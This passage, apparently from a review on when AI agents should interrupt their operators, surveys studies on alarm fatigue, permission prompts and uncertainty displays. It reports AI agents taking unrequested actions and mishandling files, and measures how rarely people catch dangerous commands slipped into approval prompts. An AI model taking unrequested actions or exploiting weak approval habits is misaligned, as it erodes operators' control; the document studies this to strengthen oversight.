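*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models software agents that share one person's attention. It penalizes each period a task stays unfinished and any searching an agent does on its own. It also has separate penalties for notifying the person and for the time they spend answering. The separation matters in practice because an agent that withdraws a question before anyone answers has still interrupted someone.

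Interruptions are more disruptive at some moments than at others. Studies summarised in *TanCRAFT* (2026), which concerns feedback during assembly work, found that unsolicited messages can make people slower, more error-prone, more annoyed and more anxious, depending on what they are doing when the message arrives. A system could wait for a better moment if it could recognise one. *Uncertainty-Aware Visual Workload Estimation for Human-Robot Teams* (Bhagat Smith, Toribio and Adams, 2024) compared two machine-learning methods for estimating a supervisor's visual workload, and the one that also estimated its own uncertainty did better.

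A cruder approach is to space the questions out. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) infers what a person is trying to do, and gives interruption a penalty that is high just after it asks a question and falls as time passes. It asks when its uncertainty, measured by the spread of its probabilities, exceeds that penalty. This prevents a burst of questions but doesn't pick out the useful ones. The spread of the coffee posterior is 0.90 before the extra fast pick and 0.95 after it, where 1 means that all candidates are equally likely. A rule based on spread would treat the two situations almost alike, although the next answer is worth nothing in one and about 0.2 in the other.

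In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulate a robot that has failed at a task and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. They assign a penalty of 1 to the right repair and 3 to a question, and a wrong repair adds 10. They assume that the person's answer is correct 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%.

| Robot's diagnosis is right | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of asking | Better choice |
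|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 7.0 | 5.4 | Ask |
| 80% of the time | 3.0 | 4.8 | Act |

The break-even point is 59%. It rises to 82% if the penalty for asking a question is 1 and falls to 24% if the penalty is 6. At a penalty of 10, the robot should never ask. Any confidence threshold therefore implies a penalty for interrupting the operator, even if the designer never consciously chose one.

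### Four timings

When uncertainty is worth the operator's attention, the software can display it permanently, show it on request, raise an alert, or stop and ask the operator.

| Timing | What the operator must do | Main risk | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always visible | Glance at it often enough | It takes attention even when nothing depends on it | Slow tasks with one or two quantities to follow |
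| On request | Suspect a problem and look | Nobody looks | Teaching and auditing |
| Alert at a threshold | Break off and check while the arm carries on | False alarms, or a warning that comes too late | Live supervision with time to react |
| Stop and ask | Answer before the arm continues | Delay, and answers given without thought | Approving costly or irreversible actions |

Displays shown only on request seem to demand the least attention, but the operator needs a reason to open them. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), people supervising robots decided when to step in mainly by watching for a robot that had stopped, slowed down or gone back over ground it had already covered. A robot arm that is uncertain about a person's preference gives none of these signs.

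The choice between an alert and a stop depends on what happens if nobody responds. After an alert, the arm carries on with its default action, whereas after a stop it waits. The operator can lose at most 1 if the arm takes the slow route, so the arm can reasonably start moving and report the choice later. If every route might damage something, waiting is safer, provided standing still does no harm.

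Designers can also combine different timings for showing uncertainty. The interface in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) has a panel that always shows the robot's confidence and a button that requests a new assessment. The robot also makes a new assessment automatically when events differ from its predictions.

### Robots that stop and ask

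Much of the recent work on robots that ask for help builds on KnowNo, a method that *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced for robots whose plans come from a language model. If the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, it should ask which one.

The language model proposes four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model scores each option. To find out how far to trust the scores, the researchers collect about 400 scenarios in which they know the right option. They set a cut-off low enough that the right option scores above it in the share of scenarios they want, say 85%. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option above the cut-off. If only one remains, it acts. If several remain, it shows them to a person, who chooses. This technique, conformal prediction, guarantees the chosen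 success rate even when the model's scores are badly calibrated, because poor scores leave more options on the list. The guarantee holds only if new scenarios resemble the 400 and the person always answers correctly.

One KnowNo experiment comes close to testing uncertainty about a learned reward. A real robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and sweets, but the robot knew only some of these preferences. With a target success rate of 75%, it completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked at 58% of steps, while a simpler method with the same planning success asked at 72%, so calibration saved the person some work. But KnowNo still interrupted the person at least once in 92% of trials.

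Part of the reason is that KnowNo doesn't account for the effort of answering a question. It asks whenever several options remain plausible, however little depends on the choice. With the coffee posterior, both routes could easily remain plausible, and the robot would stop to ask a question worth at most 0.16. *REALM* (2025) partly fixes this by weighing how much each kind of human help would reduce the robot's uncertainty against how much input the person must provide. Like KnowNo, it assumes that the person knows the right answer, which is usually fair for a question about their own laptop.

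Leaving the decision to the language model has not worked well so far. Pathak and Krishna told six open models the penalty for asking a question, then let them choose whether to act or ask. As the penalty rose from 1 to 10, three models still asked every time, and another asked in only 19 to 29% of cases at every level. Their stated confidence was no help either. For failed grasps, one model always gave its confidence as 50 and another always gave 100. These were small models, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and stronger ones may do better. Until someone shows that they do, it is safer to compute the decision outside the model, from its measured accuracy and an explicit penalty for asking.

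The same experiments suggest that simulated answers overstate how much asking helps. Without asking, four of the models diagnosed failures no better than always guessing the most common cause. They reached 70 to 81% accuracy when they asked a scripted person, whose replies used nearly the same words as the options on the list. When the reply sounded more like a bystander's ("it kept sliding right out of the fingers"), one model's accuracy fell from 79% to 54%. Operators who answer in their own words may therefore get less from a question than the value calculation predicts.

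### Alerts triggered by events

A robot can wait until it sees something unexpected before testing whether a question is worthwhile, instead of testing continually. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, simulated a delivery robot that predicts which obstacles it will see as it drives. When it sees something among the least likely 5% of its predictions, it recalculates its chance of success and may choose another destination. Each version of the robot attempted 100 deliveries per setting. Recalculating led to significantly more deliveries than a single assessment at the start when obstacles moved during the trip, but brought no benefit when the map stayed accurate.

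In the 2024 version, checking for surprise took 0.003 seconds, but recalculating the chance of success took 46 seconds on average because the robot ran ten detailed simulations. Across seven threshold settings, more sensitive triggers kept the reported confidence closer to the truth but used more computing time. A 46-second wait is acceptable for a robot that has stopped in front of a box, but the coffee arm would have finished its trip long before the warning appeared.

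The evidence that such reports help operators is weaker. In ten live demonstrations, the supervisor took control when the robot reported "very bad confidence" and handed it back at "very good confidence", but the supervisor was the first author. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), an earlier paper by the group, tested ordinary participants, who saw a report before each task. They generally gave the robot more control when it reported good prospects than when it reported bad ones, although some still left it on automatic after a bad report.

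These robots are unsure about the world, not about what their operators want, but a preference model could use surprise in a similar way, with the operator's own behaviour as the trigger. In the papers example, the software assigns only a 12% probability to the operator preferring the fast route. One override in favour of that route would not fall below a 5% threshold, but two in a row would, with a probability of about 1.4%. The arm could then report that its model of the operator's preferences may be missing something.

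Jiang and colleagues provide the best comparison of ways to alert human supervisors. Twenty people each supervised a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area for three ten-minute sessions, while also checking the labels on objects it had detected. In one session there were no alerts. In another, a fixed rule raised an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had covered no new ground in 10 seconds. In a third, the robot raised alerts using a policy learned from simulated missions. This policy was close to the value-of-information rule, because it took into account whether the robot was likely to make progress alone and whether a person's help was likely to do any good.

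| | No alerts | Fixed threshold | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | n/a | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Workload was highest without alerts, presumably because people had to keep watching the robot. So an alert can save attention as well as use it. The learned alerts also beat the fixed rule on workload and area explored, although participants rated the two about equally useful and trusted the robot no more with either. A designer who only asked operators which alerts they found useful would have missed the difference. Most participants were novices and the alerts concerned navigation, so these effects may differ in size for a display of reward uncertainty.

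### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day, of which 2%, or 20, are wrong. An alarm flags 80% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones. That sounds like a good alarm, but right decisions are so much more common that they produce most of the flags:

- 80% of 20 wrong decisions gives 16 real alarms.
- 10% of 980 right decisions gives 98 false alarms.
- Only 16 of the 114 flags, or 14%, are real.

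Reviewing 114 flags a day at 30 seconds each takes 57 minutes. An operator who approved every flag without reading it would be right 86% of the time and save nearly an hour, which helps explain how the habit forms. The resulting decline in attention, called alarm fatigue, affects real alarms as much as false ones.

Improving the system makes this worse. If only 5 decisions in 1,000 are wrong and the alarm stays the same, only 4 of about 104 flags are correct, or 4%, so the operator has even less reason to read each one.

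The designer can make the alarm stricter or more sensitive. The middle row below shows the alarm just described, and the other two are invented examples for comparison.

| Alarm | Wrong decisions flagged | Right decisions flagged | Share of flags that are real | Review time | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 12 | 20 | 38% | 16 minutes | 8 |
| Middle | 16 | 98 | 14% | 57 minutes | 4 |
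| Sensitive | 19 | 294 | 6% | 157 minutes | 1 |

The middle alarm catches four more errors than the strict one and takes 41 more minutes of review, or about 10 minutes per extra error. The sensitive alarm takes about 33 more minutes for each error it catches beyond those. If an error does as much harm as losing 20 minutes of the operator's time, the middle alarm is the best of the three. The strict alarm is better if the error is a spilt coffee that takes five minutes to wipe up, and the sensitive one might be better if it is a ruined laptop.

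If the system's probabilities are well calibrated, the designer can set the threshold for flagging a decision by dividing the time a review takes by the time an error wastes. If a review takes 30 seconds and an error wastes 10 minutes, the system should flag any decision with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. This assumes that the operator catches every error they review, which becomes less likely as the number of flags grows.

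### Approving the actions of AI agents

The largest body of data on this problem comes from AI agents that write software, handle email or make purchases. These agents ask for permission but seldom display uncertainty, so the evidence applies here only by analogy, though the user's task is much like approving a robot arm's planned paths. How often the agents ask varies widely. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes agents that mostly run a task from start to finish and leave the user to inspect the result, while others ask before each command.

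Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long worked in the second way by default. People stopped paying close attention to what they approved, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. When a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the prompts, only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

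An operator in the alarm example who caught errors at the testers' overall rate would spend 57 minutes on review and stop about two of the 16 flagged mistakes. The real figure could well be higher, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Some of the decline may also arise because people who approve quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic also ran the study to support its own product, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the gap is too large for these reservations to fully explain.

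People are more discriminating when a prompt gives them a real choice. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This fits the value-of-information rule, since a plan can be wrong in many ways that only the user would notice, and rejecting it early saves a lot of work.

Many prompts also fail to describe what is at stake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of those, approval was automatic, in some cases because users had switched the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative; it might, for example, name a script but not the files the script would delete. The equivalent for the coffee arm would be asking the operator to approve "path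 14" without mentioning the laptop.

Fewer prompts do not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved every action separately. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group that set them blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent acted, and then they said yes. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Eighteen prompts are too few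 for fatigue to be the whole explanation. Yan's explanation is that people are reluctant to commit to a rule in advance.

Removing the prompts whose answers have no value works better. If an agent runs in a sandbox, a closed environment where its commands can't damage anything important, there is little reason to ask about each command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The equivalent for the coffee arm would be to automatically approve any path where a spill could reach only bare table. An automated check can handle many of the remaining cases, though Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

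Careless approvals do further damage if a system that learns preferences treats them as evidence. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure, so a long run of approvals may reflect habit or haste rather than what they wanted. If the coffee arm counted each approval of the slow route as a choice of slow over fast, five reflexive clicks would raise the probability of w = 3 from one third to 94%. The arm would then have no reason to ask about the laptop again. The arm's software should learn only from answers where the operator saw both routes and had to choose between them.

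## Measuring what extra information costs a busy operator

Even a message worth the operator's attention adds to their workload, because they have to read it, work out what it means and decide whether to act while other work waits. The best evidence on this burden comes from experiments in which people supervised simulated military vehicles and researchers added reasons, forecasts and uncertainty to the display one layer at a time. The uncertainty was about things like fog and fuel, not about what the operators wanted, so the results apply to learned preferences only by analogy.

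Most of these experiments found no rise in workload. A workload score can stay flat for several reasons, and some of them count against the display, so this result is weaker support for showing more than it seems.

### Why workload measures disagree

Researchers measure workload in four main ways.

| Measure | How it works | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, such as NASA-TLX | People rate the task after doing it | A brief overload disappears in the average |
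| Secondary task | People do a second job, and researchers count what they miss | People may protect the second job and neglect the first |
| Response time | A clock runs from the recommendation to the decision | A slow answer may be a careful one |
| Eye tracking | A camera records where people look, for how long, and how wide their pupils are | A long look may mean interest as well as effort |

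The secondary task relies on the idea that mental capacity is limited, so a more demanding main task leaves less for anything else. If a supervisor spots 18 of 20 threats in a video feed with a plain display and only 14 with a fuller one, the fuller display probably drew attention from the feed. To catch short peaks in workload, researchers can also interrupt the task to ask for a quick workload rating, as Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) did in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*.

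These measures often give conflicting results. *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) reports an experiment in which 60 people monitored a robot while watching for threats. Fuller displays increased participants' cognitive processing but did not change their workload. By contrast, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, counts longer looks at such a display as a rise in workload.

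Both interpretations can be right, because people with time to spare can read more without feeling strained. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to approve one of the coffee arm's paths, and an uncertainty panel adds 5 seconds of reading.

| Paths to approve | Time busy without the panel | Time busy with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 a minute | 33% | 42% |
| 2.5 a minute | 83% | 104% |

At the slower pace, the operator may hardly notice the panel, and a questionnaire might not detect any added workload. At the faster pace, the operator runs out of time, so paths pile up or the operator stops reading the panel. If an experiment finds slower decisions but unchanged reported workload, the delay still matters, because a busier operator would feel it.

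Workload can also stay flat because people ignore the new information, so a tester needs some evidence that they understood it or made better decisions because of it.

Even a clear rise in workload scores can be hard to interpret. In one experiment reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues, NASA-TLX scores rose with a fuller display mainly because participants reported more *physical* demand. The fuller display only added text, and the experimenters suggested that participants had counted the extra reading as physical work.

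### Adding information in layers

Eight of the 17 experiments in that review used the US Army's transparency model, which sorts information into the system's current actions, its reasoning, and its predictions with their uncertainty. For the coffee arm, a display built up in this way might read:

- **Action:** "Taking the slow route."
- **Reasoning:** "The fast route passes the laptop."
- **Forecast:** "Arrival in 25 seconds instead of 15."
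- **Uncertainty:** "Unsure how much distance to the laptop matters."

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) explains that the levels of the display model are independent, unlike Endsley's levels of situation awareness, each of which depends on the one before. A designer can therefore leave out a level of the display. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence department, mentions a suggestion from the model that someone short of time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, but nobody had tested this at the time.

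All 17 experiments in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues compared displays with less information to displays with more. Those that showed uncertainty usually added it last, on the fullest display. If people do worse with that display, the cause could be the uncertainty itself or just having one more item on a crowded screen. If they do better, the uncertainty may have helped only because they had already read the reasons for the action. A display showing only the action and the uncertainty would help to separate these explanations, but none of the experiments included one.

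### Recommendations that were often wrong

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment that most favours showing uncertainty. College students defended a simulated military base with a fleet of unmanned air, ground and sea vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a backup, and the student chose between them. Every student completed eight missions with each of three displays.

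Plan A was wrong in three of every eight missions because the agent lacked some outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. The students received that information in messages, so they could catch the mistake by comparing the messages with the plan.

The basic display showed only the plan. A fuller one added the agent's reasons, in text and in a wheel-shaped graphic with wedges for factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest display also marked what the agent was unsure of, using faded wedges, see-through vehicle icons and short statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". The first two columns of results below come from the rates and differences that Bhaskara gives, and the last combines them for five right plans and three wrong ones.

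| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

With the last layer added, people caught many more bad plans and accepted good ones at about the same rate (the difference between 87% and 89% was not significant), so the layer did not simply make them suspicious of all plans. Neither workload nor response time rose. Students also trusted the agent's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the basic one, although their trust in its analysis did not change.

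However, showing uncertainty may not account for all of the 14-point improvement in rejecting bad plans. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe the fullest display as adding projections that included uncertainty, so the projections themselves may have helped.

The agent was also wrong far more often than most organisations would tolerate. If 375 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, a 14-point improvement in error detection would help operators catch about 52 more errors. If only 20 were wrong, they would catch about three more, and if they still rejected 11% of good plans, they would override 108 good ones. Operators would presumably learn to trust a more reliable agent, but they might also stop reading its statements of doubt.

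A follow-up experiment tested forecasts separately from uncertainty. The designers moved most of the information from the map to a panel below it, with text and a sliding scale. They compared three displays. The first showed the plan and reasons, the second added forecasts, and the third also added uncertainty. Each uncertainty statement covered what the agent did not know and what it had assumed in order to continue. For example, the agent did not know how long a search would take and assumed it would be quick. The coffee arm could do the same with "Unsure how much the laptop matters; assuming it matters a lot", so the operator would know what to correct.

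People performed best when the display showed uncertainty, and their workload did not rise significantly, but they took longer to decide. The significant differences in accuracy and decision time were between the fullest display and the one with only the plan and reasons, so it is unclear how much showing uncertainty contributed beyond showing forecasts.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, describe the comparison differently, as between a basic display, one that added reasons, and one that added both reasons and uncertainty. They too found better decisions, slower responses and no significant rise in workload with the fuller displays. They consider the delay minor and probably due to extra reading. That seems fair for someone choosing a plan to defend a base, but an operator with two seconds to stop a coffee cup would not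 have time for the extra reading.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), by Stowers, Kasdaglis and others, reports that performance and reliance on key parts of the interface increased when the interface showed uncertainty, but usability seemed to fall. A team that chose its display by satisfaction ratings would probably have removed the uncertainty information, even though it accompanied the best decisions.

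### A robot to watch, with nothing to decide

Showing uncertainty helped less when people only watched. In the squad-member experiments, participants monitored a small robot that carried supplies for a group of soldiers. The simplest display showed the robot's location and resources. Fuller displays added the main reason for its actions, then predictions of its resources and arrival time. The fullest also showed uncertainty, with half-transparent blocks for resources the robot might use and shaded areas around hazards whose position was unclear.

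*Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) compared four displays of information about a simulated robot. The researchers paused the simulation to ask participants about the robot's status, reasoning and expected outcomes. Participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better when the display included forecasts than when it stopped at reasons. Adding uncertainty to the display brought no further improvement. Trust was highest with forecasts and slightly, but not significantly, lower when uncertainty was added. The study found no difference in workload between the four displays.

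These results are weaker evidence against showing uncertainty than they look. The questions were about what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next, and knowing that a hazard's position was uncertain would not help much in answering them. Participants also could not redirect the robot, so no decision depended on the uncertainty. The students choosing between Plan A and Plan B could act on it, and this difference fits the value-of-information rule.

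Boyce and colleagues had earlier tested a simpler version with 45 students in three groups of 15. One group saw the robot's current resources. A second group also saw coloured zones for shelling, communications and terrain, which helped explain changes in those resources. The third group saw the zones, projected resources and uncertainty, with fainter colours for less certain zones.

| | Resources only | Resources and zones | Resources, zones, forecasts and uncertainty |
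|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on why a resource fell | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| Trust before and after (one scale) | 54.6 → 52.7 | 57.2 → 60.7 | 61.5 → 60.1 |
| Average workload score | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |

The first group did badly on the question in the top row because its display did not contain the answer. The comparison between the other two groups is more useful. Adding forecasts and uncertainty to the display made no significant difference to situation awareness. Trust rose only in the group that saw zones without forecasts. Because forecasts and uncertainty were added together, it is impossible to tell which was responsible for the difference in trust.

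The researchers found no significant effect on workload either, but this experiment could easily have missed one. Workload scores were 4.2 points higher with the fullest display than with the display with zones. Based on the spread of scores within the groups, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is about −8 to +17, so the fullest display might have reduced workload a little or increased it considerably. The experiment had a good chance of detecting a true difference only if it was at least about 17 points, which is larger than the 12-point gap between no alerts and learned alerts in the experiment with the four-legged robot.

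### When one more detail makes things worse

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) showed how adding a little information to a good explanation can undo its benefit. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles, watched for threats and answered messages from their commander. An agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes and was correct about two-thirds of the time.

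One group received only the suggestion. Another also received the reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third group saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as "1 hour". The age was accurate and could have mattered, since fog may clear in an hour, but participants had to work out for themselves whether it had.

In the first experiment, participants knew little about the alternative route. Those who saw only the reason accepted significantly fewer bad suggestions than either of the other groups. Those who also saw the report's age were about as complacent as those who received no reason. This harm did not show up in workload scores or response times, neither of which differed significantly between the groups.

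People who saw only the reason made the fewest mistaken acceptances, yet they gave RoboLeader the lowest trust scores and its interface the lowest usability scores. Trust was highest when the screen also showed the report's age. People may have taken the extra detail as a sign of competence, although the experiment did not test this.

The age of a report is not a statement of uncertainty, so this result doesn't show that uncertainty makes people complacent. It is still relevant to designers who would rather show raw evidence than a probability. A coffee arm could report that its operator last compared routes past the laptop three weeks ago, but the operator would then have to decide whether three weeks matters. The arm could instead say, "You have compared these routes only once, so your next answer could change which one I take," which gives the same sort of evidence and explains what follows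 from it.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. The reasons then had little effect on complacency, and differences between people mattered more. Participants who described themselves as less prone to complacency did better than the others when reasons appeared. This may be because reasons help mostly when they tell the operator something new. An operator who can see the laptop gains little from a message that it is on the table. A message about how much the laptop counts in the arm's decisions could be more useful, because the operator can't see that.

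Forecasts can also make operators perform worse. Bhaskara describes an earlier experiment by Wright's group in which people planned routes for soldiers and a robot with limited fuel and battery power. They used more fuel when the display showed the predicted effect of each route on resources than when it showed only the reasoning. They also spent longer at each checkpoint with either display than with the basic one.

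### What the experiments say about uncertainty alone

Only some of these experiments separated uncertainty from the other additions.

| Experiment | What the last step added | Decisions or understanding | Time | Workload | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Uncertainty, possibly with forecasts | 14 points more bad plans rejected | No rise | No rise | Higher than with the plan alone |
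| Follow-up with separate layers | Uncertainty | Best performance, but no clear gain over forecasts | Slowest | No significant rise | Mixed |
| Squad member, four displays | Uncertainty | No further gain | Not compared | No difference | Slightly lower, not significant |
| Boyce and colleagues | Forecasts and uncertainty | No further gain | Not compared | No significant difference | No gain |

The two studies that isolated uncertainty do not establish that showing it raised or lowered performance once operators already had forecasts. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, report from two studies that trust rose as displays became more transparent but stopped rising once uncertainty was added, which may be a good result for a fallible system.

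The clearest cost is time. It appeared in an experiment that let people take longer, and it would matter most in one that didn't.

### Air traffic advice fitted to the controller

MAHALO, a European research project on air traffic control, comes closer to preference learning than the vehicle agents, which did not learn what their operators preferred. MAHALO's software detected aircraft on course to pass too near each other and suggested how to separate them. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, the project studied how the advice's transparency and conformance affect controllers' understanding, trust, acceptance, workload and performance. Conformance means how closely the advice matches the way a controller would solve the problem.

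*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* explains why the project varied both the personalisation of the advice and its transparency. A controller may not understand why the software did the right thing, or may understand its reasons for doing something that still seems strange. An experiment that changed only the explanations would not show whether people disagreed with the advice or didn't understand it.

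About 35 controllers in Italy and Sweden took part in the simulations. The researchers compared advice fitted to each controller's own past solutions, advice fitted to the group's, and advice that the software had optimised. They combined these with three levels of explanation: a baseline, one with more about the traffic problem, and one with more about the proposed solution.

CORDIS reports that controllers were more open to systems that matched their preferred solutions and did not increase their workload. They were willing to use the software but less keen to accept everything it proposed. This suggests that the match between advice and controller also affects workload, perhaps because people can check a solution faster if they would have chosen it themselves. If so, a preference model that learns well should gradually become less tiring to supervise, whatever its display. The finding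 does not show that more explanation lowers workload.

A controller who quickly approves familiar solutions may miss the times when they are wrong. An optimised solution may look strange and still be better, so how often people accept advice is a poor measure of its quality.

MAHALO displayed no uncertainty. Its personal models had too few examples from each controller for normal training, so the researchers used conventional data analysis to produce the personal advice. With so few examples, a preference model's uncertainty should be high. The experiment shows how people respond to advice that resembles their own choices, but not how they would respond to a message such as "based on only a few of your past solutions".

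### What the reviews add

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments on transparency in safety-critical work and narrowed 1,575 papers down to 17, more than half of them from the military. They sorted the experiments by what people had to do, which matters because the burden of extra information depends on the job.

| People's task | Experiments | Effect on performance | Effect on workload |
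|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to proposals | 6 | Usually better at accepting good ones and rejecting bad ones; mixed results for speed | No change found |
| Supervise and intervene | 5 | Mostly better | Usually lower or unchanged, with one increase |
| Monitor only | 6 | Few measurements | Mixed |

An operator who approves the coffee arm's paths has a job like the one in the first row, where the evidence is most encouraging. A live supervisor's job is like the one in the second or third row. No row covers the job of a teacher or an auditor.

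Only two of the 17 experiments found an increase in workload, but the others may have missed one. Van de Merwe and colleagues could compare only the experiments' conclusions, because the original papers reported their statistics too unevenly to combine the numbers. If a fuller display really added 5 points to people's workload scores, an experiment comparing two groups of 15, with the spread that Boyce and colleagues found, would produce a significant result only about one time in eight. Most such experiments would therefore report no difference.

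Some experiments, however, found that extra information reduced workload. When operators can see a fact on the display, they don't need to remember it or work it out. In one experiment in the review, people supervising unmanned aircraft reported lower workload when the display showed what the aircraft could do.

The most realistic evidence comes from nuclear power. Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three simulator experiments with licensed crews. In the first two, the interface showed the activity of automatic controls next to the equipment they controlled, and also provided further displays and spoken feedback. Crews found the task less complex, responded faster to faults and detected more problems. In the third, software ran procedures for the whole plant, and separate screens showed its activity. Workload stayed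 the same, but crews detected fewer problems and checked the plant's information less often.

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate screens drew attention away from the plant, and that crews struggled to monitor the plant and the software at once. The automation had also changed, so the experiment can't show that the screens' location was the cause. Still, the coffee arm's supervisor is already looking at the planned path, so it would be sensible to mark the arm's uncertainty about the laptop there before adding another panel.

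Bhaskara's earlier review is more cautious, concluding that some transparency helps but too much may reduce performance. It covers five studies, whereas van de Merwe and colleagues cover a broader range of work, but the two reviews largely answer different questions. One examines whether a more transparent display works better than a less transparent one, while the other also looks closely at what each additional layer achieves. A first explanation can be very useful even if the fourth item on the same screen adds nothing.

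An experiment outside the military programme also gives little reason to think more advanced information always helps. Daronnat et al. (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, tested six visual explanations on 180 people online. Explanations meant to help people perceive the situation led to better performance, while those meant to help them understand it increased trust. Descriptions of the situation worked better than instructions about what to do. When a system is unsure of a preference, this favours telling the operator "unsure about the laptop" rather than "slow down", at least if the operator has time to choose a response.

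### From vehicle plans to preferences

The finding most likely to carry over is that showing uncertainty helps when operators have information the system lacks. The agent with Plan A had no information about the commander's latest intent, and people who saw its uncertainty were better at noticing when the plan no longer fitted. An operator's own preferences are a similar kind of missing information. A preference display could help even more because it can point to the missing information directly, whereas the vehicle agent displayed uncertainty about matters such as fog, and people had to remember the commander's intent themselves.

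Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues give an example that resembles a reward function still more closely. An agent explains that it planned around three constraints, and an operator who knows that one is unimportant tells it to consider only the other two. The researchers expanded the Army's model in 2018 to include this two-way exchange, partly because newer systems could learn from people. In the experiments described above, though, participants could only accept, reject or watch.

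That limits what we can conclude from the time measurements. In a vehicle experiment, spending 5 seconds reading about a plan benefits only that mission, but if a coffee-arm operator spends 5 seconds on a message about the laptop and then answers it, the answer can improve every later trip.

The finding of unchanged workload carries over less well. Fog, fuel and arrival times are familiar, and people can find many of them on a map, while the weight on a feature is more abstract. Studies that measure workload while people read explanations of a reward function or teach a robot provide more direct evidence than any of the vehicle experiments. People may also find it harder to state a preference than to check a fact, particularly a preference they have never considered, such as how close a cup should pass to a laptop.

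A designer who needs an answer for a particular system will probably have to run a test. For the coffee arm, it could compare four displays:

| | No uncertainty | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **No reason** | Path only | Path and uncertainty |
| **Reason** | Path and reason | Path, reason and uncertainty |

Comparing the columns within each row shows the effect of displaying uncertainty with and without a reason beside it, which the layered experiments could not show. Operators should use the displays in different orders so that practice doesn't favour one. The test should include a relaxed pace, the fastest pace expected in real use, and a second job such as watching for people near the table. Some planned paths have to be wrong. A separate run should have an error rate close to the real one, to test whether operators keep reading the display when mistakes are rare.

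The designer should record which bad paths operators stop, which good ones they reject, how long they take and how they rate their workload. Asking them afterwards, for example, which of the arm's preference estimates was least certain would show whether they had read the message. If the difference in workload ratings between two displays has a standard deviation of about 15 points across operators, the test needs around 35 operators to estimate the average difference to within 5 points. With ten operators, the margin would be about 11 points, too wide to support a claim that the uncertainty display adds no workload.

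## Choosing how much detail of the learned reward to show

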